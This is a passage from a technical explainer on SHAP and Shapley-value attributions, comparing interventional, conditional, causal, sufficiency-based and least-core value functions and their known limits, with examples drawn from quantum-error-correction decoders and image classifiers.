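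For a quantum decoder, an obvious reference is the syndrome of all zeros, in which no check has fired. SHAP then divides the change in output from this reference among the checks that fired. The bar chart shows zero for every other check, even if the decoder located the error by using the fact that one of them did not fire.

The mean is an awkward reference for a bit. A bit that is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise has a mean of 0.5, a value that never occurs in training. For example, the tiny networks f(b) = ReLU(2b − 1) and g(b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2b) both output 0 when b is 0 and 1 when b is 1, so they behave identically on real codes. But at 0.5, f outputs 0 and g outputs 1. With 0.5 as the reference, a bit of 1 therefore gets a credit of 1 in f and 0 in g. Using 0 and 1 as separate references and averaging the results gives it a credit of 1/2 in both networks.

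### Averaging over background data

Merrick and Taly prove that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the single-reference values over all background inputs. A user can therefore see how much a bit's credit varies between references, which the average alone doesn't show. The conditional rule can't be broken down this way, because the inputs it averages over change with the coalition.

Averaging removes the need to pick one reference, but the user still has to pick the distribution. Merrick and Taly show how much this choice matters with a model that decides whether a removals firm should hire someone. The model outputs 1 if the applicant is a man who lifts well, and 0 otherwise. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly, and 10% are women who lift badly. The table gives the exact attributions for a man who lifts well.

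| Source of the absent values | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole applicants from the data (KernelSHAP) | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature separately from the data | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Applicants who match the present features (conditional) | 0.028 | 0.472 |

KernelSHAP's rule gives lifting nine times as much credit as being male, even though the model treats the two inputs identically and the applicant has a 1 for both. This is because 90% of applicants are male, so replacing that feature with a value from the data usually leaves it unchanged. The same would happen with syndrome bits. If two checks must both fire for the decoder to output a correction, the one that fires more often in the background data gets the smaller attribution.

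### Two bits that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the interventional and conditional rules on a decoder that copies the first of two identical bits to its output and ignores the second. Half the codes are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The table shows the payoffs at (1, 1) for this decoder and for one that outputs the average of the two bits.

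| Bits present | Copying, interventional | Copying, conditional | Averaging, interventional | Averaging, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| bit 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| bit 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP values** | **1/2 and 0** | **1/4 and 1/4** | **1/4 and 1/4** | **1/4 and 1/4** |

Under the interventional rule, adding bit 1 always raises the copying decoder's payoff by 1/2, and adding bit 2 never changes it. Under the conditional rule, whichever bit is added first reveals the whole code and is credited with the full 1/2, so each bit gets 1/4 on average over the two orders.

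Bit 2's nonzero attribution is consistent with the axiom that a null player gets zero because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, the axiom applies to the game v, not the decoder f. In the conditional game, bit 2 alone raises the payoff from 1/2 to 1, so it is not a null player, even though the decoder never reads it.

The conditional values are also the same for both decoders. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that any two models that agree on all real data get the same conditional values, because the conditional rule evaluates models only on real data. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a conditional bar chart whether a decoder reads one of two redundant bits or both.

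The interventional values do separate the two decoders, but only by running them on inputs that never occur. To find the payoff of bit 1 alone, the method fills in bit 2 from the background data. Half the time this produces the code (1, 0). Suppose a decoder is correct on both real codes and outputs a for (1, 0) and b for (0, 1). Its interventional SHAP values at (1, 1) are then

φ₁ = (1 + a − b) / 4 and φ₂ = (1 − a + b) / 4

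The split between the bits depends entirely on a and b, which have no effect on the decoder's performance on real codes. The copying decoder has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives SHAP values of 1/2 and 0. A decoder with an unbounded score could output 5 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Its SHAP values would be 1.5 and −1, though it is just as accurate as the others.

### Inputs that the data would never contain

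Researchers call the region where real inputs lie the data manifold, and an input outside it is off-manifold. Frye and colleagues explain why a mixture of two real inputs is usually off-manifold. If a few hidden factors generate many features with little noise, the features must satisfy many constraints, and a mixture will probably violate some of them. This probably applies to the 16-bit optical codes for handwritten digits. The test images produced fewer than 3% of the possible codes, so a mixture of two codes could easily be one that no digit produces.

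Training does not teach a network to give sensible outputs on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If absent pixels are replaced with black, this tendency could strongly affect the SHAP map for a picture of a real dog. Because the attributions depend on off-manifold inputs, people can also manipulate them.

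Frye and colleagues measured the problem on artificial data with a known structure. Each of 20 features was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit, except that in 1% of cases the first five features read the opposite value. A tree-based detector identified these outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest SHAP values. Interventional explanations failed this test a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level, because mixing normal inputs produced new outliers, which the detector flagged. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

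The experiment shows that interventional values can be a poor guide to what makes an input unusual. It is weaker evidence that the values misdescribe the detector, because the researchers judged correctness by how they had generated the data, and a detector might achieve perfect accuracy without relying equally on all five features.

The same team compared the two rules on a network that classified black-and-white handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The conditional maps clearly showed the pen strokes, while the interventional maps were fainter and more diffuse. Under the interventional rule, the network made useful predictions only when most of the real pixels were present, so nearly all the credit came from large coalitions. A map that looks more like a digit may not be a better account of the network, because conditional values can highlight a stroke pixel that predicts the digit even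 if the network ignores it.

Conditional values are also hard to compute for images, since almost no two images share the same values in a large set of pixels. Frye and colleagues tried two solutions. One trains a generative model to fill in the absent pixels plausibly. The other trains a substitute network to predict the classifier's output from a partly hidden image. They scored each by the mean squared difference between the payoff of a coalition and the classifier's output on the full image. On the digits, the substitute network scored 0.0121, the generative model 0.0257 and the interventional rule 0.0448. The exact conditional rule minimises this score by definition, so a lower score means that a method comes closer to that rule, not that the rule is the right one. Both solutions add a second model, whose errors affect the map.

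### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. To make KernelSHAP practical, they then assumed that features were independent, which turned the calculation into the interventional one. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this assumption can produce very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and developed ways to estimate the conditional values. Janzing and colleagues argued instead that the supposed approximation was the right quantity, and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

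Their argument depends on the difference between a property of an object and the number a user enters for it in a program. The two normally match, but the user can enter any number. The program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set its value and draw the others from their usual distribution. Observing an input's value, unlike setting it, changes what one should expect of the others, so the conditional rule mixes that input's effect with the effects of inputs correlated with it.

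Each team tested its method against its own definition. Aas and colleagues measured how close their estimates came to the conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct attribution as the weight times the feature's difference from its mean, which is the interventional value for a linear model. These experiments show how well each method computes its target, but they can't show which target is right.

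Sundararajan and Najmi add two objections to the conditional rule. First, they trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and although the model used only three of its ten features, the conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven. Second, when data is so sparse that every value in an input is unique in the dataset, knowing any one feature identifies the whole input. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so on average every feature gets the same share, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be, and they found no clear way to choose that threshold. Short binary codes have less of this problem because the same patterns recur, but with a 24-bit syndrome, a large coalition may match no other example in the data.

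Frye and colleagues defend the conditional rule by arguing that interventional values are unreliable even for someone who cares only about the model, because computing them means testing the model on inputs where its behaviour is uncontrolled. They also point out that, under the conditional rule, if the model's output equals the true probability of the target given the inputs, the payoff of a coalition is the probability of the target given the features in that coalition. The SHAP values then measure how well each feature predicts the target.

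They checked this on a survey of drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten features. This is a strong argument for using the conditional rule to measure how informative a feature is. It also explains why the rule credits bits that a network doesn't use.

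*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests each rule on a task that should suit it. The first task used a model that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was expected because the model was linear in the log odds, so a feature's interventional value was exactly the change this step produced.

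The second task was to find the genes that determined a drug response. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. However, a different linear model, which spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with the interventional rule. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

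In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more skeptical of both methods and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which has little to do with what it learned from the data. Conditional values can change when the analyst counts more features as players, even if the added features are exact copies of existing ones.

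A small decoder shows how large the second effect can be. It outputs the product of two independent bits, A and B, each of which is 1 half the time. At (1, 1), the conditional values are 3/8 for each bit. Now add a third bit, C, that always equals B and that the decoder ignores. The decoder's output doesn't change, but the conditional values become 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. B's bar shrinks by more than half, and A's grows slightly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports a similar effect in a linear model that predicted mortality from four features. Adding body mass index as a player reduced the relative importance of those four features, even though the model never read body mass index.

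One proposed remedy averages only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. If C is a copy of B, it is then always added after B and receives zero attribution. Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the attributions depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. They acknowledge, however, that conditional values can reveal when a model relies on a stand-in for a feature it doesn't read, as when a lender's model discriminates by neighbourhood.

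For a decoder, the choice between the interventional and conditional rules depends largely on whether the impossible inputs could become possible. An engineer who wants to know what happens if one check breaks needs the decoder's output at (1, 0), because a stuck sensor would produce that input. The interventional rule uses this output, though it combines it with outputs on many other mixtures. The conditional rule leaves out (1, 0), which suits a physicist who wants to know which checks carry information about an error.

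### Correlated measurements in particle physics

The dispute largely disappears if the inputs are independent, so some researchers choose their inputs accordingly. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) did this in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* for networks that tell whether a quark or a gluon started a jet, a spray of particles from a high-energy collision. Gluon jets usually contain more particles and are wider.

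Vent and colleagues first trained a small network on four standard measurements, including the number of particles and the width of the jet. To a physicist, the SHAP values for width had the wrong sign, because narrowness pushed the output towards "gluon". They attribute this to the correlation between width and particle number. The network had learned that a narrow jet with many particles is typical of gluons, but the interventional rule varied the two measurements as though they were unrelated.

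They then replaced width with a ratio that also describes the jet's shape but correlates less strongly with particle number. The signs for this ratio, particle number and a measure of how energy is spread now matched expectations. The network also separated the two kinds of jet slightly better, with its score rising from 0.863 to 0.872 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In another network with several correlated inputs, the energy measure changed both its rank and its apparent direction, though it still carried the same physical information. With three nearly uncorrelated inputs, the SHAP ranking agreed with a separate analysis of a larger jet classifier.

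Vent and colleagues describe the original signs as a failure of the attribution method, not of the network. That is right if the plot is meant to describe jets. But the signs may have described the network accurately, since a network that has learned to associate narrow jets with gluons when there are many particles could well respond to narrowness this way. Changing the inputs to fix the signs also changes what is being explained, because new inputs require a new network. The designer of an optical code could train it to produce less correlated bits, but someone explaining an existing quantum decoder has to work with whatever correlations the code and the noise create.

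### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional values can mislead even someone who cares only about the data. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

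Suppose the test shows a glucose level of 133. After 20 grams of carbohydrate, the expected level is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the result points to diabetes. After 120 grams, the expected level is 133 without diabetes, so breakfast alone explains the result. Once the glucose level is known, then, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. The conditional SHAP values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a careless reader could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

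Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two separate causes. Knowing the value of a collider creates a statistical link between its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley), removes this link by changing the payoff. When feature Xⱼ joins a coalition S, the usual conditional calculation for a target Y credits it with

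E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]

cc-Shapley instead credits it with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The operator do(S) means that an outside intervention sets the features in S, which cuts them off from their normal causes. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it carries no information about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its credit, and knowing the size of the breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose level.

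The interventional SHAP rule also sets values by hand, but it sets a network's inputs, whereas cc-Shapley intervenes in a model of the world. cc-Shapley scores describe how the features relate to the target and don't depend on which network someone later trains. A network that corrects for breakfast uses the breakfast measurement to cancel noise, even if that measurement's cc-Shapley score is zero.

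Martin and Haufe also tried the method on measurements of eight proteins, predicting the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. On its own, a high level of PKC went with a slightly higher level of PKA. PKC's conditional SHAP values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the positive relationship. This agreement is encouraging, but a feature's effect on its own is not always the right standard, because some features are informative only in combination.

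The method requires a causal graph, which shows what causes what, and in most applications nobody knows the graph for certain. Martin and Haufe did not apply it to images, because a causal graph requires each variable to always mean the same thing, and a given pixel may be part of a loop in one digit and empty background in the next. A syndrome bit has a fixed meaning, and the layout of the code determines which errors can flip it, so a graph would be easier to draw. Computation would still be a problem, because with 24 bits, each bit has more than eight million possible contexts, and the method currently fits two models for each context.

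## Can single-bit scores reveal the rule a decoder applies?

Single-bit scores do not determine the rule behind them, even when the decoder has only two bits and the SHAP values are exact. Suppose bits a and b are independent and each is 1 half the time, so the interventional and conditional rules give the same payoffs. One decoder outputs the parity of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Another applies the linear rule (a + 1 − b)/2. Both output 1 for the input (1, 0), where their payoffs are as follows:

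| Bits present | Parity | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With parity, the first bit adds nothing and the second adds 1/2, in either order. With the linear rule, each bit adds 1/4 in either order. Each bit's SHAP value is 1/4 under both rules, so the bar charts are identical. Yet for the input (0, 1), the parity decoder outputs 1 and the linear decoder outputs 0.

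A second plot, at (0, 1), would distinguish these two decoders, because both parity scores are still 1/4 there but both linear scores are −1/4. Over all four inputs, the two parity scores always rise and fall together while the linear ones vary independently, so correlations between SHAP values can carry information that a single plot lacks. The scores in each plot, added to the starting value, give the output for that input, so plots for every possible input would reveal every output. But anyone who can run the decoder on every input can read off those outputs without the scores.

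### Parity of many bits

The same thing happens with the parity of n bits. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) write a bit's Shapley value as the average, over coalition sizes from 0 to n − 1, of the bit's mean contribution to coalitions of that size. If any bit is missing, the parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the payoff stays at 1/2. A bit therefore contributes only to the coalition that contains all the others, where it moves the payoff by 1/2. Its SHAP value is 1/(2n) if the output is 1 and −1/(2n) if the output is 0, whatever the bit's own value.

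Another decoder might output the fraction of bits that match a stored pattern. If the input equals the pattern, the output is 1 and each bit again gets 1/(2n). With 24 bits, both decoders produce 24 bars of about 0.021. Flipping one bit changes the parity decoder's output from 1 to 0 and the pattern-matching decoder's output from 1 to 23/24.

Bars also get shorter as a parity involves more bits. Each bit gets 1/4 in a parity of two bits and 1/8 in a parity of four, although flipping any one bit reverses the output in both cases. Ranking bits by bar length would therefore put bits in large parities below bits in small ones only because the large parities contain more bits.

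This matters for quantum decoders because parity appears throughout their task. A syndrome bit is the parity of a set of possible errors, and whether the logical qubit fails also depends on the parity of certain errors. When checks are repeated over several rounds, a check signals a new error when its result differs from the previous round's, so a network that receives the raw results has to compute parities between rounds.

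Real checks fire much less than half the time, which changes the SHAP values. Suppose two independent bits are each 1 only 5% of the time. For a parity decoder at (1, 0), the bit that fired has a SHAP value of about 0.90 and the other bit has 0.0025. For a decoder that just copies the first bit, the values are 0.95 and 0, which look almost the same on a bar chart. At (1, 1), the parity decoder outputs 0 and each bit has a value of −0.0475. Those bars are tiny, yet resetting either bit to 0 would change the output to 1.

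### Interaction values

Shapley interaction values give a score to each pair of features. They measure how much more two features add together than they add separately, averaged over the coalitions the pair could join:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ), summed over every S ⊆ N ∖ {i, j}

With two bits there is only one term, which in the opening example is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 for parity and 1 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 0 for the linear rule. The two decoders therefore have different interactions, even though their single-bit scores are the same. The interaction also reveals the pair that fired together in the 5% example, where it is −1.8 despite the tiny bars.

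Single-bit scores can leave out part of a decoder's rule, as a three-bit example from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows. The decoder copies bit 1 when bit 3 is 0 and bit 2 when bit 3 is 1, so bit 3 acts as a selector. With all inputs equally likely, the SHAP values for bits 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 1, 1) are 1/8, 3/8 and 0, so the plot has no bar for the selector.

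The pairwise interactions recover the decoder's rule. By convention, SHAP splits each pair's interaction equally between the pair's two cells in the interaction matrix and puts the rest of each bit's score on the diagonal, so each row sums to that bit's SHAP value.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bit 1** | 1/4 | 0 | −1/8 | 1/8 |
| **Bit 2** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
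| **Bit 3** | −1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Bit 3 increases the weight of bit 2 and decreases the weight of bit 1, as a selector set to 1 should. These two effects cancel in bit 3's row, so its single score is 0.

Calculating all the pairwise values exactly takes no extra runs of the network, because it uses the same 2ⁿ payoffs as the single scores. Estimating them by sampling is harder, because each term combines four payoffs instead of two, which tends to make it noisier, and there are many more values to estimate. A 24-bit syndrome has 276 pairs and a 784-pixel image has 306,936. A decoder that maps one 784-pixel image to another has more than 240 million pairwise values per input, too many for anyone to look through.

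Pairwise interaction values don't determine the rule either. Consider a decoder that outputs the parity of three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. At an input where the output is 1, each bit has a SHAP value of 1/6 and each pair has an interaction value of 1/4. The table compares this decoder with one that applies a different rule but has the same single-bit and pairwise values at that input.

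| Bits flipped from the input | Parity | Other decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/2 |

Only the three-way interaction distinguishes the two decoders, since it is 1/2 for parity and 0 for the other. Similarly, any analysis limited to interactions among fewer than n bits can miss an n-bit parity.

If the bits are independent and the background data include both values of each, the interactions of every order at one input are enough to determine a decoder's output for every other input. But n bits have 2ⁿ such interactions, as many as there are possible inputs, so listing them all saves no work over running the decoder on every input. Pixels have many possible brightness levels, so even a complete list at one image would not determine the output for other images. Even knowing every output would not reveal the mechanism, since two networks can compute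 the same parity by different steps.

### The logical critique

Huang and Marques-Silva introduced the selector to argue that SHAP values can be misleading about which features matter at all, a stronger claim than that single scores are incomplete. They and their colleagues have argued this since 2023, using a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for an output if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

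At (1, 1, 1), the selector decoder has two minimal sets of bits that guarantee an output of 1. Bits 1 and 2 form one set, because both possible sources are 1. Bits 2 and 3 form the other, because bit 3 selects bit 2. All three bits are therefore relevant, including the one that scores 0.

Equivalently, a bit is irrelevant if no minimal change that alters the output involves it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) illustrates this with a decision tree on four bits. When all four are 0, the only minimal sufficient set is bits 2, 3 and 4, and flipping any one of those three changes the output. No minimal change includes bit 1, so it is irrelevant.

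*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) set out the kinds of failure to look for, including relevant features that score 0 and irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones, and found examples by searching small Boolean functions. The later *Refutation* paper proved that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features. In one of its four-bit examples, the output is 1 only if bit 4 is 1 and exactly one of the other bits is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and bits 1, 2 and 3 guarantee that by themselves, so bit 4 is irrelevant. Yet bit 4 has the largest SHAP value, 0.17, while the other bits get about −0.12 each.

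SHAP can give a score of 0 to the only relevant feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a classifier with two bits and a third feature that can be 0, 1 or 2. Its classes are named 0, 1, 4 and 7. If feature 1 is 1, the class is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the class is 0 in four of the six cases, 4 in one and 7 in one. At the input (1, 1, 2), only feature 1 is relevant. If the class names are treated as numbers and all 12 inputs as equally likely, the SHAP values for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/12 and −1/2.

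This example depends on averaging class names, which users have no reason to do. SHAP plots for classifiers normally explain the score of one class. If the output is instead 1 for "class 1" and 0 for any other class, the output always equals feature 1, and the SHAP values become 1/2, 0 and 0.

That reply doesn't work for decoders whose output is a genuine quantity. The same paper has a two-bit example of this kind:

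| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), bit 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so bit 2 is irrelevant. The payoffs are 3/4 with neither bit present, 1 with bit 1, 5/4 with bit 2 and 1 with both. Bit 1 raises the payoff by 1/4 if it is added first and lowers it by 1/4 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0. Bit 2's SHAP value is 1/4. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a more general version, in which the outputs in the first two rows are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Bit 2's score is then α, which can be arbitrarily large, while bit 1's score stays at 0.

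A decoder that outputs a probability of logical failure could behave this way. If it outputs 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four rows of the table, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are 0 and 0.05. The 2026 paper also constructs continuous functions with the same problem, so it isn't confined to lookup tables. A yes-or-no output is safer in this respect because, if a single bit guarantees a "yes", adding that bit can never lower the payoff, so its score can't cancel to 0.

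It is unknown how often trained networks produce such cases. The *Refutation* paper gives lower bounds on the number of Boolean functions with each problem, which grow extremely fast with the number of bits. For nine bits, at least 65,534 functions have a relevant feature that scores 0. But there are about 10¹⁵⁴ Boolean functions of nine bits, so this bound, which the paper describes as loose, doesn't show that the problem is common. The paper notes that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023 and points readers to the public reviews.

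The main reply to the critique is that SHAP values measure something other than relevance. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each depends on the assumptions that define it. Relevance concerns guarantees about one output, whereas SHAP compares that output with an average over other inputs. In the four-bit example, the output can be 1 only when bit 4 is 1, so learning that bit 4 is 1 raises the average output. The decoder also uses bit 4 in the ordinary sense, since flipping it changes the output at (1, 1, 0, 1), and the bit is irrelevant only to the output at (1, 1, 1, 1).

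This reply justifies the numbers but not the common reading of them. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier work on Shapley explanations, according to which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives a contribution of 0. The null player axiom is narrower than that, and it doesn't imply that a feature with a score of 0 has no influence. A user therefore can't rely on the axiom to conclude from a missing bar that the bit could change without affecting this particular output.

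Relevance also has weaknesses as a standard. A feature is either relevant or not, and a single strange input can make it relevant even if that input would never occur as a real syndrome or image. In a large image network, almost every pixel probably has some combination of pixel values that makes it relevant.

### A value function based on guarantees

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the value function, and propose replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency:

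v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley values of this game are 0 for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. In the two-bit example, bit 1 now gets 1 and bit 2 gets 0. At (1, 1, 1), the selector decoder's scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the plot again shows a bar for the selector. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, the new definition avoids all the known bad cases, while smaller changes to existing SHAP software remove only some of them.

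However, it doesn't help with the opening example. At (1, 0), the parity rule and the linear rule each need both bits to guarantee an output of exactly 1, so each bit gets 1/2 under either rule and the bar charts are again identical.

The new game is also difficult to compute, because confirming that a set is sufficient requires ruling out every counterexample. For complex networks, the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs and counts a set as sufficient if nothing in the sample contradicts it. With hundreds of pixels, a small set might pass only because no other image in the sample has the same values at those pixels.

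Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and focuses on the top few features. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. This fits their results for a network that classified handwritten digits, where overlap on 20 images averaged 0.0 and reached at most 0.06, but not their results for decision trees, where it averaged 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on a six-bit selector. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things. For digit images, the top five may be an unstable basis for comparison because many pixels have similar scores.

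### What attributions cannot tell about nearby inputs

The failures so far involve particular functions, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general limit on what a user can infer from attributions. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity is the same as in Shapley's axioms.

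The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, roughly one in which a model's behaviour near the input can vary while its behaviour elsewhere compensates. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The inputs are continuous quantities, such as pixel brightness.

Let f(t) be a score that depends only on one pixel's brightness t, where every brightness from 0 to 1 is equally common in the background data. Its mirror image, f(1 − t), has the same average, and the two scores are equal when the brightness is 0.5. By completeness, the pixel then gets the same attribution under both. But if brightening the pixel slightly would raise the first score, it would lower the second. The same problem arises in a network that adds up separate effects of many pixels, because SHAP gives each pixel the attribution it would get alone.

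Suppose a user sees only the attributions and must decide whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Whatever rule the user follows, there are models for which the chance of being right when the score would rise, plus the chance of being right when it would fall, is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem also covers other questions about behaviour near the input, such as whether a feature has any effect there.

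This is a worst-case result. Completeness and linearity can't guarantee that an attribution method does better than guessing, but SHAP may still be informative about some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

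Several routes remain open:

- If the model is linear, a user who knows how far a pixel is from its average can recover its weight from its SHAP value.
- A gradient shows the effect of a very small change, although gradients are not complete and say little about larger changes.
- A user who has a definite question can test it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether brightening a pixel by 10% raises the score of this image, two runs are enough.

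The mirror-image argument doesn't apply directly to bits, because it requires a feature that can move in either direction from its present value, and a bit can only flip. If a decoder adds up separate effects of independent bits, the sign of a bit's exact SHAP value shows which way flipping it would move the output. For syndrome bits, the uncertainty therefore comes from interactions between bits, and parity is the most extreme case.

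Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a separate limit for rankings. When features are collinear, meaning they vary together, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the order of two collinear features is a coin flip. As a remedy, they average SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The average may well be more stable, but it describes the ensemble, so an engineer explaining one particular decoder still needs that decoder's own scores.

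### The least core

Another response is to keep the game and divide the payoff by a different principle. In October 2026, Nagarajan and colleagues proposed the least core, a concept from the 1970s, as a complement to the Shapley value for image classifiers. Instead of averaging what each player adds, it tries to give every coalition at least what that coalition could earn alone. This is often impossible for all coalitions at once, so the definition allows a shortfall ε. An allocation x belongs to the least core if its shares add up to the full payoff and, for every coalition S,

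x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε

where x(S) is the total share of S's members and ε is the smallest non-negative number that makes this possible.

The motivation is what the paper calls a contextual distractor, a feature that lowers the score of the chosen class when added to the rest of the image but may raise it when little else is visible. Suppose A and B are two halves of a cat and D is a red marker. The cat score is 1 for D alone, 4 for either half, 5 for either half with D, 10 for both halves and 9 for the whole image. The marker raises the score by 1 when it appears alone or with one half, but lowers it by 1 when added to both halves, so its Shapley value is 1/3. In the least core, ε is 1 and the marker's share is 0. This is closer to the marker's effect on the complete image, but it still doesn't show that removing the marker would raise the score.

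The researchers created this situation in a real network by training it to recognise dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog image, 30% of the cat images and no bird images. In cat images, the marker tended to raise the cat score when most of the cat was hidden and to lower it when the cat was clearly visible. The marker's Shapley value was higher than its least-core share in most of the 100 cat images tested.

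The researchers found similar cases in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a largely visible scene lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire's Shapley value was 3.60 and its least-core share was 0.85. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, yet its Shapley value was 3.76 and its least-core share was 1.77. These regions illustrate the difference between the methods but don't show how common it is, because the researchers kept only regions that raised the score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones.

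The least core lacks several advantages of the Shapley value. Calculating it exactly requires one constraint per coalition, or about 10¹⁹ constraints for the 64-patch images in the marker experiment. The researchers instead used 6,400 random coalitions. They cite related work in which such sampling made harmful features harder to identify.

The least core can also contain many allocations. In the cat example, A's share can be anything from 4 to 5, with B getting the rest of the 9. For the two decoders at the start of this section, with payoffs measured from the starting output of 1/2, the linear rule has a single allocation of 1/4 to each bit, while parity allows any non-negative split of 1/2 between the bits. The set of allocations therefore differs between the rules, but a bar chart shows only one number per bit. A common choice is the most equal allocation, which gives 1/4 to each bit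 for parity as well.

By Shapley's uniqueness result, the least core must also break at least one of his axioms. It satisfies efficiency but not linearity, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it, but the underlying difficulty remains. When a network adds up separate effects of its pixels, the least core contains only one allocation, the SHAP values, so the two mirror-image scores still get identical attributions.

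## What have bit-importance plots shown about real decoders?

In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Lukas Bödeker, Luc Kusters and Markus Müller used SHAP to study a trained quantum decoder. Their plots highlighted the pairs of bits that a good decoder should combine. But those bits also tend to fire together in the data, so much of the pattern could appear whatever the decoder does with them. The changes that Bödeker and his colleagues recorded during training are better evidence about the network itself.

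### The Steane code and its flags

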